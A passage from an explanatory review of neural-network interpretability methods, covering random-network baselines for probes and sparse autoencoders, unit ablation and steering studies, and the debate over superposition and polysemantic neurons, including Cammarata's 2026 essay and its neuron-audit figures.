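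The third experiment examined the claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The null networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, but had random weights in the other layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location, and probes could still recover about 38% after all the random layers. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the null networks, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. The layers after the embeddings therefore add only a little to what a probe can read. The model may still have learned geography, because the embeddings are also trained.

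More broadly, the paper recommends treating any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, and reporting its uncertainty, the nulls it outperforms and whether the claim is descriptive or causal. In response to the objection that better methods would make this unnecessary, the paper argues that many of the improved methods, such as limiting a probe's complexity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, which seems reasonable as long as the researcher doesn't later present the hypothesis as a finding.

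### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAE features are supposed to be better units than neurons, and their high description scores are an important part of the evidence. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested that evidence with null networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, using 100 million tokens of text, and did the same for three kinds of random model. The first kind had the weights from before training, the second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third was like the second but kept the trained embeddings. Separately, as a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token had a different input each time.

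A Llama model with 70 billion weights described 100 features sampled from each SAE. It was then given excerpts with some tokens marked, and judged from the description alone whether the marked tokens activated the feature. On this test, SAEs trained on random models scored about as well as SAEs trained on trained models, and both scored far above the control. The random models were also closer to the trained models than to the control on measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations.

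The control suggests why. In a random network, each word still enters as the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature that fires on that word. Such features are easy to describe and score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In random models, it stayed low in all layers, and features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. The description scores did not reflect this difference.

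Heap and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why random layers might preserve structure. Suppose that activations x are a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus noise, where the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few features are active, but in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. In toy experiments, random networks also seemed to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in real transformers.

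Other researchers seem to have accepted the experiment but disputed how much it proves. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others considered the results valid but thought that the description pipeline partly explained them. That fits the evidence on single-token features, which this kind of scoring rewards as much as abstract ones. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average description score is not evidence of learned computation, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their reasoning also applies to neurons, where a high average score isn't evidence of learned computation without a comparison with a random network.

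Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B but fixed parts of them at random values. In one version the decoder's directions were fixed, in another the encoder's weights were fixed, and in a third the decoder's directions could move but had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of their random starting points. These SAEs did almost as well as normal ones:

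| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

They also tested SAEs on artificial data where they knew the 3,200 true features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them.

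The version with movable directions is not fully random, though. A vector that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma's activations, which have 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn a good deal about the model, and their high scores may partly reflect that. The versions with fully fixed decoders or encoders are fairer nulls, but even those learn their remaining weights from the trained model's activations. They can test whether the scores require a fully learned set of features, but not whether the scores require a trained model at all, which Heap and colleagues' random transformers can test.

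## Does a selective unit matter to what the network does?

A unit can show a pattern that passes every test in the previous section and still have no effect on the network's answers, because later layers may not use its output. The first systematic ablation results, in 2018, suggested that selective units matter no more than others, and researchers were still working out how to interpret this in 2023.

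### Ablating selective units

Morcos and colleagues ablated units in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the ten classes of photographs in CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They fixed one unit at a time at zero for every test image and recorded how much this raised the network's loss, the error score that training minimises. In the convolutional networks, they treated a whole channel as one unit. They then compared the rise in loss from ablating each unit with that unit's class selectivity index.

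In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095, and ablating many of the highly selective units did almost no damage. In the CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units was no more harmful than ablating unselective ones. Mutual information predicted damage no better than selectivity did.

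Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods for understanding networks through such units could be misleading. They added that they had measured selectivity only for classes, not for features such as curves or textures.

That caveat matters a lot for the negative correlation, most of which came from the early layers. An edge detector there helps with every class, so it has a low class selectivity index and removing it does a lot of damage, but it can still be very selective for edges. In the later layers, where preferring one class is a more plausible function for a unit, selectivity and damage were unrelated.

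The study's main experiment compared networks trained on images with true labels to networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. When the researchers removed more and more units in random order, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy faster. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on true labels, the five that did best on new images also tolerated ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any one unit, so ablating a single unit would look harmless in the networks that people want to understand.

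### Losses on single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that removing a unit can sharply lower accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Without it, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Those two losses lower the overall average by only (23 + 15) / 365, about 0.1 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

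For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than one point.

The largest accuracy loss among 365 classes will be partly due to chance, which is the selection problem from the previous section. Each class had 200 test images. If an ablation changed whether the network was right on a random 10% of them, a typical class's accuracy would change by about 2 points and the worst of the 365 would fall by 6 or 7. Chance could explain some of the smaller losses, but not a loss of 50 points. As a control with the same selection, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, as in Network Dissection, and ablated random directions instead of units. The largest class losses were smaller than those from ablating real units.

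The more selective a unit was, the less its removal hurt overall accuracy, as in the earlier study, but the more it hurt the worst-hit class. To see whether statistics could also predict which class would suffer most, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to units from three networks and tested it on units from two others. Using only each unit's selectivity for every class, the classifier picked the right class 38% of the time, far above the roughly 0.3% expected from guessing among 365 classes. But it was wrong for most units, so an analyst who knows which class a unit prefers still has to run the ablation to find out which class suffers most.

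The damage grows quickly as more units are removed. For each class, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing five units this way lowered the accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. The last convolutional layer has 256 units, so recognizing a given scene depends heavily on about 4% of them.

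The two studies are compatible, as the second points out, because a unit can be nearly irrelevant to average accuracy but important for a handful of classes.

### Training networks without selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos raised a different objection in *Selectivity considered harmful*. Ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units in the first place. Ablation can also mislead when several units do the same job, because removing any one of them will have little effect.

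Their solution was to control selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

loss = classification error − α × S

S is the class selectivity index, averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. S excludes the output layer, which has to be selective in any classifier.

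In ResNet18, a classifier with 18 layers, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, the results were:

| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | Not distinguishable from α = 0 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| +5 | Above 0.35 | About 25% |

Moderate pressure against selectivity improved accuracy by two points, and the network did worse than normal only when average selectivity fell to about 0.10. Pressure in favour of selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest strength tested. A second network, trained on CIFAR-10, gained nothing from lower selectivity but lost only about two points when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. A third lost about one point when selectivity fell by a factor of 10.

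The penalty might just move selectivity from single units to mixtures of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the mixture with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not just moved into mixtures. In those two layers, which are close to the output, the maximum hardly changed, so directions that separate the classes survived even though the individual units had become less selective.

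This is good evidence that an image classifier can work well without class-selective units. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because a network trained with the penalty may work differently. An ordinary AlexNet still loses much of its ability to recognise waterfalls when one unit is removed. The penalty also acts only on selectivity for classes, so a network with a very low score could still have many units that detect fur, wheels or curves.

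### Selective units early in training

Networks learn many class-selective units, which is odd if they don't need them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer ImageNet classifier through all 90 epochs (passes through the training images) of its training.

Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs and levelled off in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last group of layers. At different stages of training, the researchers ablated units starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with ablation in random order. In the early and middle layers, removing the selective units did more harm in the first epochs than later, but even then it did less harm than removing units in random order.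 The selective units were more important than random ones only in the last group of layers, where they stayed important throughout training.

They then applied the selectivity penalty to the early and middle layers, with α = −20. When the penalty was active from the start, the network learned significantly less well. When it began after five epochs, or even after one, accuracy was almost normal. A network that had the penalty for only the first few epochs took more than 20 epochs to recover.

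Ranadive and colleagues conclude that many selective units in a trained network are left over from the beginning of training. They speculate that the network starts out as a nearly linear function, so the early layers can learn crude class detectors that the later layers pass on directly. In support, they found that early and late layers had unusually similar activations in the first epochs. They leave open how early selectivity helps. A penalty of this strength might also disrupt the first steps of learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity. At α = −1, a penalty applied from the start made little difference.

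If the conclusion is right, training could produce a striking unit in an early or middle layer that appears in no randomised network, yet has little effect on what the finished model does. Comparison with a randomised network can't detect this, because it tests only whether training produced the unit.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known selective unit in a language model is the sentiment neuron, which Alec Radford and colleagues reported in 2017. It was in a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer. The network was trained only to predict text, but the neuron's activation tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

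Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest ablated this neuron in 2019. Leavitt and Morcos describe the effects on performance as equivocal, and Ranadive and colleagues call them mixed. In the same year, however, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos thought the two findings were hard to reconcile and suspected that the reliance on ablation could explain the conflict.

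A unit can predict a property very well and still be dispensable. Suppose that ten units each carry the sentiment of a review, plus independent noise with half the standard deviation of the sentiment signal, and that the network uses their sum. Each unit has a correlation of 0.89 with sentiment, and the sum has a correlation of 0.988. If one unit is ablated, the sum of the other nine still has a correlation of 0.986, and the network's behaviour hardly changes. Ablating all ten would remove the information completely.

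Ablating the unit would also have no effect if the network never used it. An analyst therefore can't tell from that experiment whether the unit is one of several copies or just a by-product, and the two cases require very different descriptions of the network.

### What to put in the unit's place

An ablation can replace a unit's activation with zero, with the unit's average, or with its value on another input chosen at random (resampling). The choice can change the result a great deal, as two artificial units show. Unit A activates at 10 on 1% of inputs and at 0 on the rest. Unit B activates at 4.9 on half of the inputs and at 5.1 on the other half.

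| Replacement | Effect on unit A | Effect on unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Changes 1% of inputs, by 10 | Changes every input, by about 5 |
| Average | Changes 99% of inputs by 0.1 and 1% by 9.9 | Changes every input by 0.1 |
| Resampled | Changes about 2% of inputs, by 10 | Changes about half of inputs, by 0.2 |

Zero is a natural choice for unit A because the unit is at zero when it doesn't fire. But the later layers have never received a zero from unit B. They may depend on its constant 5 much as they would on a fixed number in the weights, so setting the unit to zero could wreck the output even though the unit carries almost no information about the input. Setting it to its average avoids this problem.

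Resampling keeps every value realistic and breaks only the link between the unit and the input. But it makes unit A fire on about 1% of inputs where it should be silent, and a false alarm can do more damage than a missed detection. The resampled value may also be inconsistent with the other units, which still respond to the original input.

Morcos and colleagues compared the first two options on CIFAR-10 networks and found, to their surprise, that setting units to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. They used zero from then on. Their networks applied ReLU, so many units were probably more like unit A than unit B. When an analyst fixes many units like A at their averages, each one adds a little false activity on nearly every image. The CIFAR-10 result may not apply to gated neurons, whose activations can also be negative.

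Polysemantic units create a further difficulty. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, any of the three replacements removes both, and the damage to text about cars will look like a side effect of removing "cat". *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models, even the neurons most closely tied to a concept are polysemantic, but that each concept tends to produce its own range of activations, with little overlap. It proposes changing a neuron only when its activation is in the range for the target concept. In the example, the analyst would set the neuron to zero only when its activation is typical of cats. This depends on the ranges staying separate on text the analyst hasn't examined.

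### One unit or many

If ten units carry the same signal, only ablating them together shows that the network depends on it. Rana Ali Amjad and colleagues found this pattern in 2018, according to Leavitt and Morcos. When they ablated single units, they confirmed that selectivity did not predict importance, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity seemed to be beneficial.

There are too many possible groups of units to test them all. A layer of 256 units has 32,640 pairs, and the 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B have about 105 billion. The analyst therefore has to choose groups using some other measurement, such as similar activations or output weights. The greedy search by Zhou and colleagues is another option, but it can miss two units that do the same job, because removing either one alone has no effect and the search has no basis for picking the first.

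The amount of redundancy depends on the training method. One common technique, dropout, silences random units at each training step, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could withstand this by copying information into just enough other units. In their digit networks, accuracy held up until the share of ablated units exceeded the share that dropout had silenced in training. Past that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

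Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout on its last convolutional layer, silencing half of that layer's units at a time. Ablating a single unit there then reduced accuracy on any one class far less, and Network Dissection found far fewer interpretable units in the layer. The layer before it became more sensitive to ablation, perhaps because it had taken over some of the specialised work. Overall accuracy was only two points lower. So whether a unit is important can depend more on how the network was trained than on what the unit represents.

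Copies are a passive form of redundancy, but later components can also actively compensate for an ablation. Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component adds an extra 2 when the first one is missing. The ablation then lowers the score by only 1, which is the right number for predicting what the network will do without the component. To describe what the component normally does, the analyst can measure its full contribution of 3 by holding the later components at their original values during the ablation.

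The choice of inputs matters as much in language models as the choice of classes did in AlexNet. Suppose a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, and ablating it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.5, which is a lot. The average loss over all text rises by only 0.0005. To learn what the neuron does, an analyst should measure the damage where it fires, then check that there is little elsewhere.

Ablating every neuron separately also takes a lot of computation, so analysts often estimate the effects first. A common estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation between two similar prompts by the gradient, which is how strongly the output score responds to a small change in the neuron. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post, applied this estimate to Google's Gemma-2-2B. It reports that looking at activations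 alone was usually uninformative, while the neurons this estimate ranked highest had a disproportionate influence on the next token. A ranking by estimated influence should find influential neurons in almost any network, so this result is not evidence that neurons are meaningful units. But it suggests that an analyst who starts from activation patterns may examine the wrong neurons.

### Forcing a unit up or down

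Steering is the opposite of ablation. Researchers force a unit to be active and see what the network does. If increasing a single neuron's activation makes a chatbot talk about the sea, the neuron can evidently influence that behaviour. Redundancy can hide a unit's effect in an ablation, but not in this test.

In 2026, hobbyists published catalogues of single neurons in language models that supposedly add a topic or a quirk to a chatbot's replies. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, cite replication reports from October 2026 in which the effects varied with how strongly the neuron was pushed, the model's numerical precision and the test method. They tried four of the published neurons in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, while trying to make a fictional texting partner guarded but still friendly. One neuron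 inserted the word "partner", another brought up sleep, a third made the model repeat the prompt or drop the character, and a fourth produced repetitive nonsense. None gave the intended style. This isn't a clean failure to replicate, because the hobbyists hadn't published most of these neurons for that purpose, and the "Sleepy" neuron did introduce sleep.

They then searched for a neuron of their own. They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, ran all 16 through the model, and ranked neurons by the difference in average activation between the two kinds of reply, adjusted for the size of each neuron's output weights. After trying several candidates, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. To steer it, they added a constant to its activation at every token:

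added activation = d × m / |w_out|

Here w_out is the neuron's output weights, m is the typical length of the model's vector for a token at that layer, and d is the dose. A dose of 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as the typical one for any neuron, so pushes on different neurons are comparable.

Three language models, which didn't know the condition, rated the replies for interpersonal distance from 1 (fully engaged) to 5 (noncommittal). Each condition had 27 replies:

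| Condition | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Three random neurons, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

Each random neuron in the table also made the replies more distant. On rater B's scores, one had almost half the effect of neuron 7515 at the same dose. If the steered model had been compared only with the normal one, this general effect would have seemed specific to neuron 7515.

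Neuron 7515 beat all three controls with every rater, but three controls are too few to show how unusual it is among the layer's 9,216 neurons. Beating all three gives a p-value of 1/4 by the counting rule for null networks in the previous section. Lowering that p-value would take more controls, such as 100 random neurons, rather than more replies per neuron.

A further test varied the neuron's dose during a conversation, with positive doses on some turns and negative doses on others. The raters judged that the replies moved in the planned direction for 18 to 21 of the 24 planned mood changes, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. Human evidence is more limited, because only one reviewer's answers were recorded. That reviewer found many pairs of replies about equally distant, and usually chose the steered reply when there was a difference.

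Steering with neuron 7515 had other effects too. When asked for 9 times 6, the unsteered character answered correctly in all three trials, while the character steered at a dose of 0.3 did so in one. In the other two it avoided the question, sometimes with remarks like "Who cares about math", which could count as distance or as a general loss of cooperation. At a dose of 0.5, the replies became vaguer instead of colder. Raters also found the steered replies somewhat less coherent at lower doses.

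Even a specific and reliable steering effect would test only the neuron's output weights, not when it normally fires. Adding a constant to an MLP neuron's activation at every token is the same as adding a fixed multiple of its output weights. Steering another neuron with the same output weights would therefore produce the same replies, even if that neuron normally fired on recipes. Chawla and Dhiman showed that the added vector can make the character more distant. To show that the model uses the neuron for this, they would also have to ablate it in conversations where the model is guarded without steering, and find that the replies become warmer.

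Multiplying a neuron's activation keeps the connection to its inputs, because a neuron that is inactive on a token stays inactive. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does this for questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, such as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. It multiplies one neuron's activation by factors from 0 (ablation) to 2. In more than half of the examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

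The type of error makes this more convincing than a simple drop in accuracy. The model gave the intermediate answer, "Texas", as it would if it had completed the first step and missed the second. General damage would be unlikely to produce that particular mistake so often. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could switch an answer in their tasks, but they used GPT-4's descriptions to choose which neurons to test. The neuron in this experiment had the highest estimated influence in a group that the researchers had already linked to naming capitals. It was therefore one of the neurons most likely to have such an effect, and the result doesn't show how many others have a comparable role.

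## Are single neurons the right units to analyse?

An analyst learns little from ablating a neuron whose value mixes several unrelated things. For several years many researchers believed that such mixing was normal in large networks, and they turned from neurons to learned features such as those of an SAE. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped establish that belief argued that it was a mistake. The disagreement is about how many neurons respond to more than one thing and why they do. The leading theory of why comes from networks small enough to work through by hand.

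### Superposition in a toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to pass a list of features through a layer with fewer neurons than features, and then to rebuild the list. If x is the list and h holds the neurons' values, then:

h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to bring x̂ close to x. Suppose there are three features, "cat", "car" and "lemon", each of which is 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, but only two neurons. One good solution sets b to zero and gives the features directions 120 degrees apart, namely (0.87, 0.5), (−0.87, 0.5) and (0, −1):

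| In the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Rebuilt cat, car, lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Lemon | 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The network recovers any feature that appears alone, because the other two features' directions have negative dot products with its direction and ReLU sets the negative results to zero. It makes errors only when features appear together.

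The alternative is to give cats and cars a neuron each and ignore lemons. If each feature independently appears in 1% of pictures, ignoring lemons gives an average squared error of 0.01, while sharing the neurons gives about 0.00015. If each appears in half of the pictures, sharing is slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5. Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in their trained networks, which kept only the most important features when features were common and stored more of them in overlapping directions as features became rarer.

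Neuron 2 fires equally for cats and cars, and describing its positive and negative poles separately doesn't help, because cats and cars are both on the positive pole. They share a neuron only because they seldom appear together. The arrangement is also arbitrary, since rotating all three directions by the same angle would work just as well and would give each neuron a different mixture. If real networks worked like this, we would learn very little about how a network organises its knowledge by listing what a neuron responds to.

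Unlike a real network, the toy network has no nonlinearity in its hidden layer, so individual neurons have no advantage over other directions. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons during training.

### Sparse probing

A sparse probe, a classifier that can use only k of a layer's neurons, can test how many neurons it takes to recognise a feature in a real model. The analyst labels text by whether it has the feature, such as being in French, and picks the k neurons that best separate the two groups. They then fit a classifier to those neurons and test it on held-out text. If the probe does well with k = 1, some neuron tracks the feature closely. If it improves slowly as k grows, the information is spread over many neurons.

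Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* for more than 100 features in seven language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In early layers, features such as the phrase "social security" were spread over several neurons, each of which also fired for unrelated phrases, as superposition predicts. In middle layers, some neurons seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as the language of the text. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature.

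A successful probe doesn't prove that a neuron represents the feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) looked for neurons that respond to 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase had an average AUROC of 0.988, so it was nearly always more active on text with the phrase than on text without it. But the text that activated each of these neurons most almost never contained the phrase. For example, a neuron that responds to American cities would separate "New York" from most text, even if it responded most strongly to "Chicago". For learned features, the same check found the right phrase 75.6% of the time.

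Those phrases are good evidence that some things a model handles have no dedicated neuron. It is less clear whether the model represents each phrase as a distinct feature, and Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain.

### Comparisons with learned features

One commonly cited polysemantic neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It comes from a small language model described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research. The researchers proposed analysing learned features instead of neurons, and found the features much easier to describe.

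Much of the later support for learned features comes from scores that language models assign, but Heap and colleagues found that random networks can also produce high scores of this kind. Tests with people avoid part of this problem. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared neurons in image models with features from a dictionary, a set of directions learned from a whole layer's activations. In its experiments, 481 participants found the dictionary features easier to interpret, especially in deep layers.

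This is stronger evidence about readability than an automatic score, but it only shows what people can recognise in pictures. A direction can produce a coherent set of pictures even if the next layer doesn't use that direction.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* makes a similar comparison for AlexNet, using principal components instead of a learned dictionary. The most important components explained the network more completely than the most important neurons did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. This is evidence against using neurons as the units of analysis, but it doesn't support superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than neurons and the components are all perpendicular, so nothing has to overlap.

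### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. The simplest example of polysemanticity without superposition has two features and two neurons. If neuron 1 computes cat + car and neuron 2 computes cat − car, both neurons respond to both features, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. This happens because the directions that represent the features are not aligned with individual neurons.

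A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated things because the analyst lacks the concept that unites them. A comment on the same post gives the hypothetical example of a unit that computes entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Its activation rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy would conclude that the unit was polysemantic.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the layer is rotated, changing the axes is enough. If it has true superposition, the analyst needs more directions than there are neurons. If the analyst lacks the concept that the neuron represents, neither remedy is needed, and training an SAE could obscure the concept by splitting it into pieces the analyst finds familiar.

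### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Nick Cammarata reopened the question on 15 October 2026 with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most apparent polysemanticity has ordinary causes, and that the field should go back to studying neurons directly. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an AI start-up. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the polysemantic cat-and-car neuron famous, and started the OpenAI project that described the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

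His alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and, as training continues, comes to detect related patterns, then patterns related to those. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find its examples unrelated, because they would have missed how each step followed from the one before.

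According to the superposition theory, things share a neuron when they rarely occur together, whatever they mean, whereas according to recursive generalization they share one when the network treats them as similar, although the similarity may not be obvious to a person.

Cammarata's best-known case is a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, concluded that it was not responding to some subtle property the two share. When Cammarata looked at the pictures again, he saw a V shape in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to pool-table corners and bullet-train noses, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for a fox's face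 but not a dobermann's.

The pool table and the train support the V-shape explanation, because nobody would have expected them from "cats and cars". But according to HeadTopics, a 30 October revision of the essay says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. It is therefore unclear how much of the response the V accounts for. Researchers could test this as they did for the curve detectors, by drawing plain V shapes at many angles and by editing the V out of pictures of cats and cars. The original neuron also fired for cat legs, which a V shape doesn't obviously explain.

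The essay, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, describes a second case, a neuron in a language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. The mixture looked arbitrary until Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. He also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. Describing such neurons only with nouns would miss what they have in common.

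Cammarata also disputes the interpretation of the circuit that first persuaded him of superposition. In InceptionV1, a car detector in one layer feeds a set of neurons in the next that mostly detect dogs. He and Chris Olah had thought this let the network store "car" without dedicating neurons to it, so that later layers could read it back out. That storage is useful only if a later neuron reads the combination, and he now says none does. To his knowledge, no one has published a second circuit with the required structure.

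He tested superposition most directly by retraining image models. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn, and he judges 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that a smaller network should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, he found that the neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has several specific ones.

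If others confirm that finding, it would be hard to reconcile with a simple version of the toy model, and it would show that polysemanticity depends on architecture as well as on the number of neurons. However, it rests mainly on one researcher's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and it concerns image classifiers. The toy model predicts superposition for rare features, and a language model has to handle many more of those than InceptionV1 does.

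### 1.7%, 70% and 90%

According to the essay's preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. He contrasts them with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he recently audited 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons using modern AI tools and judged that about 70% have one main meaning.

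| | 2023 project | New GPT-2 XL audit | Qwen3-32B audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What they counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| Standard | Description predicts activations well | One main meaning | One main job |

The 1.7% appears to come from a test of how well descriptions predict neurons' activations. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, 5,203 of the model's neurons had descriptions that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. That is 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons. At the stricter score of 0.8 that OpenAI used when it announced the results, the share was well under 1%, but neither threshold measures whether a neuron has one meaning.

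A neuron can easily fail the 2023 test even when a person could name its main meaning without difficulty. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose such a neuron's activation is 10 on one token in 10,000, always about the Titanic, and 1 on one token in 100, about the related topics. The strong and weak activations then contribute about equally to the variance, so a description that says "the Titanic" would account for only about half of it, despite being right about every strong activation.

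The Qwen figure also counts poles rather than whole neurons. If 90% of poles have one job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one job in 81% of neurons, and those two jobs can still be unrelated. This matters less for GPT-2 XL, whose nonlinearity produces only slightly negative activations. But the increase from 70% to 90% still combines a change of model with a change in what the auditors counted.

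The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest comparison, because the network didn't change between 2023 and 2026. The rise must come from better tools, a different standard or both, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. In a review that otherwise welcomes the essay, thezvi likewise warns that 1.7% and 90% aren't directly comparable.

The sampling error on the 70% is easy to calculate. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, the 95% margin is

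1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.040

or about 4 percentage points. That covers only the luck of the draw. Suppose that the judge correctly passes 95% of the neurons with one main meaning, but also passes half of those without one. The judge would then report 70% when the true share was 44%, and auditing every neuron in the model would give the same wrong answer. To correct for this, an auditor needs the judge's error rates on neurons whose meanings are already known, or at least its agreement with other judges.

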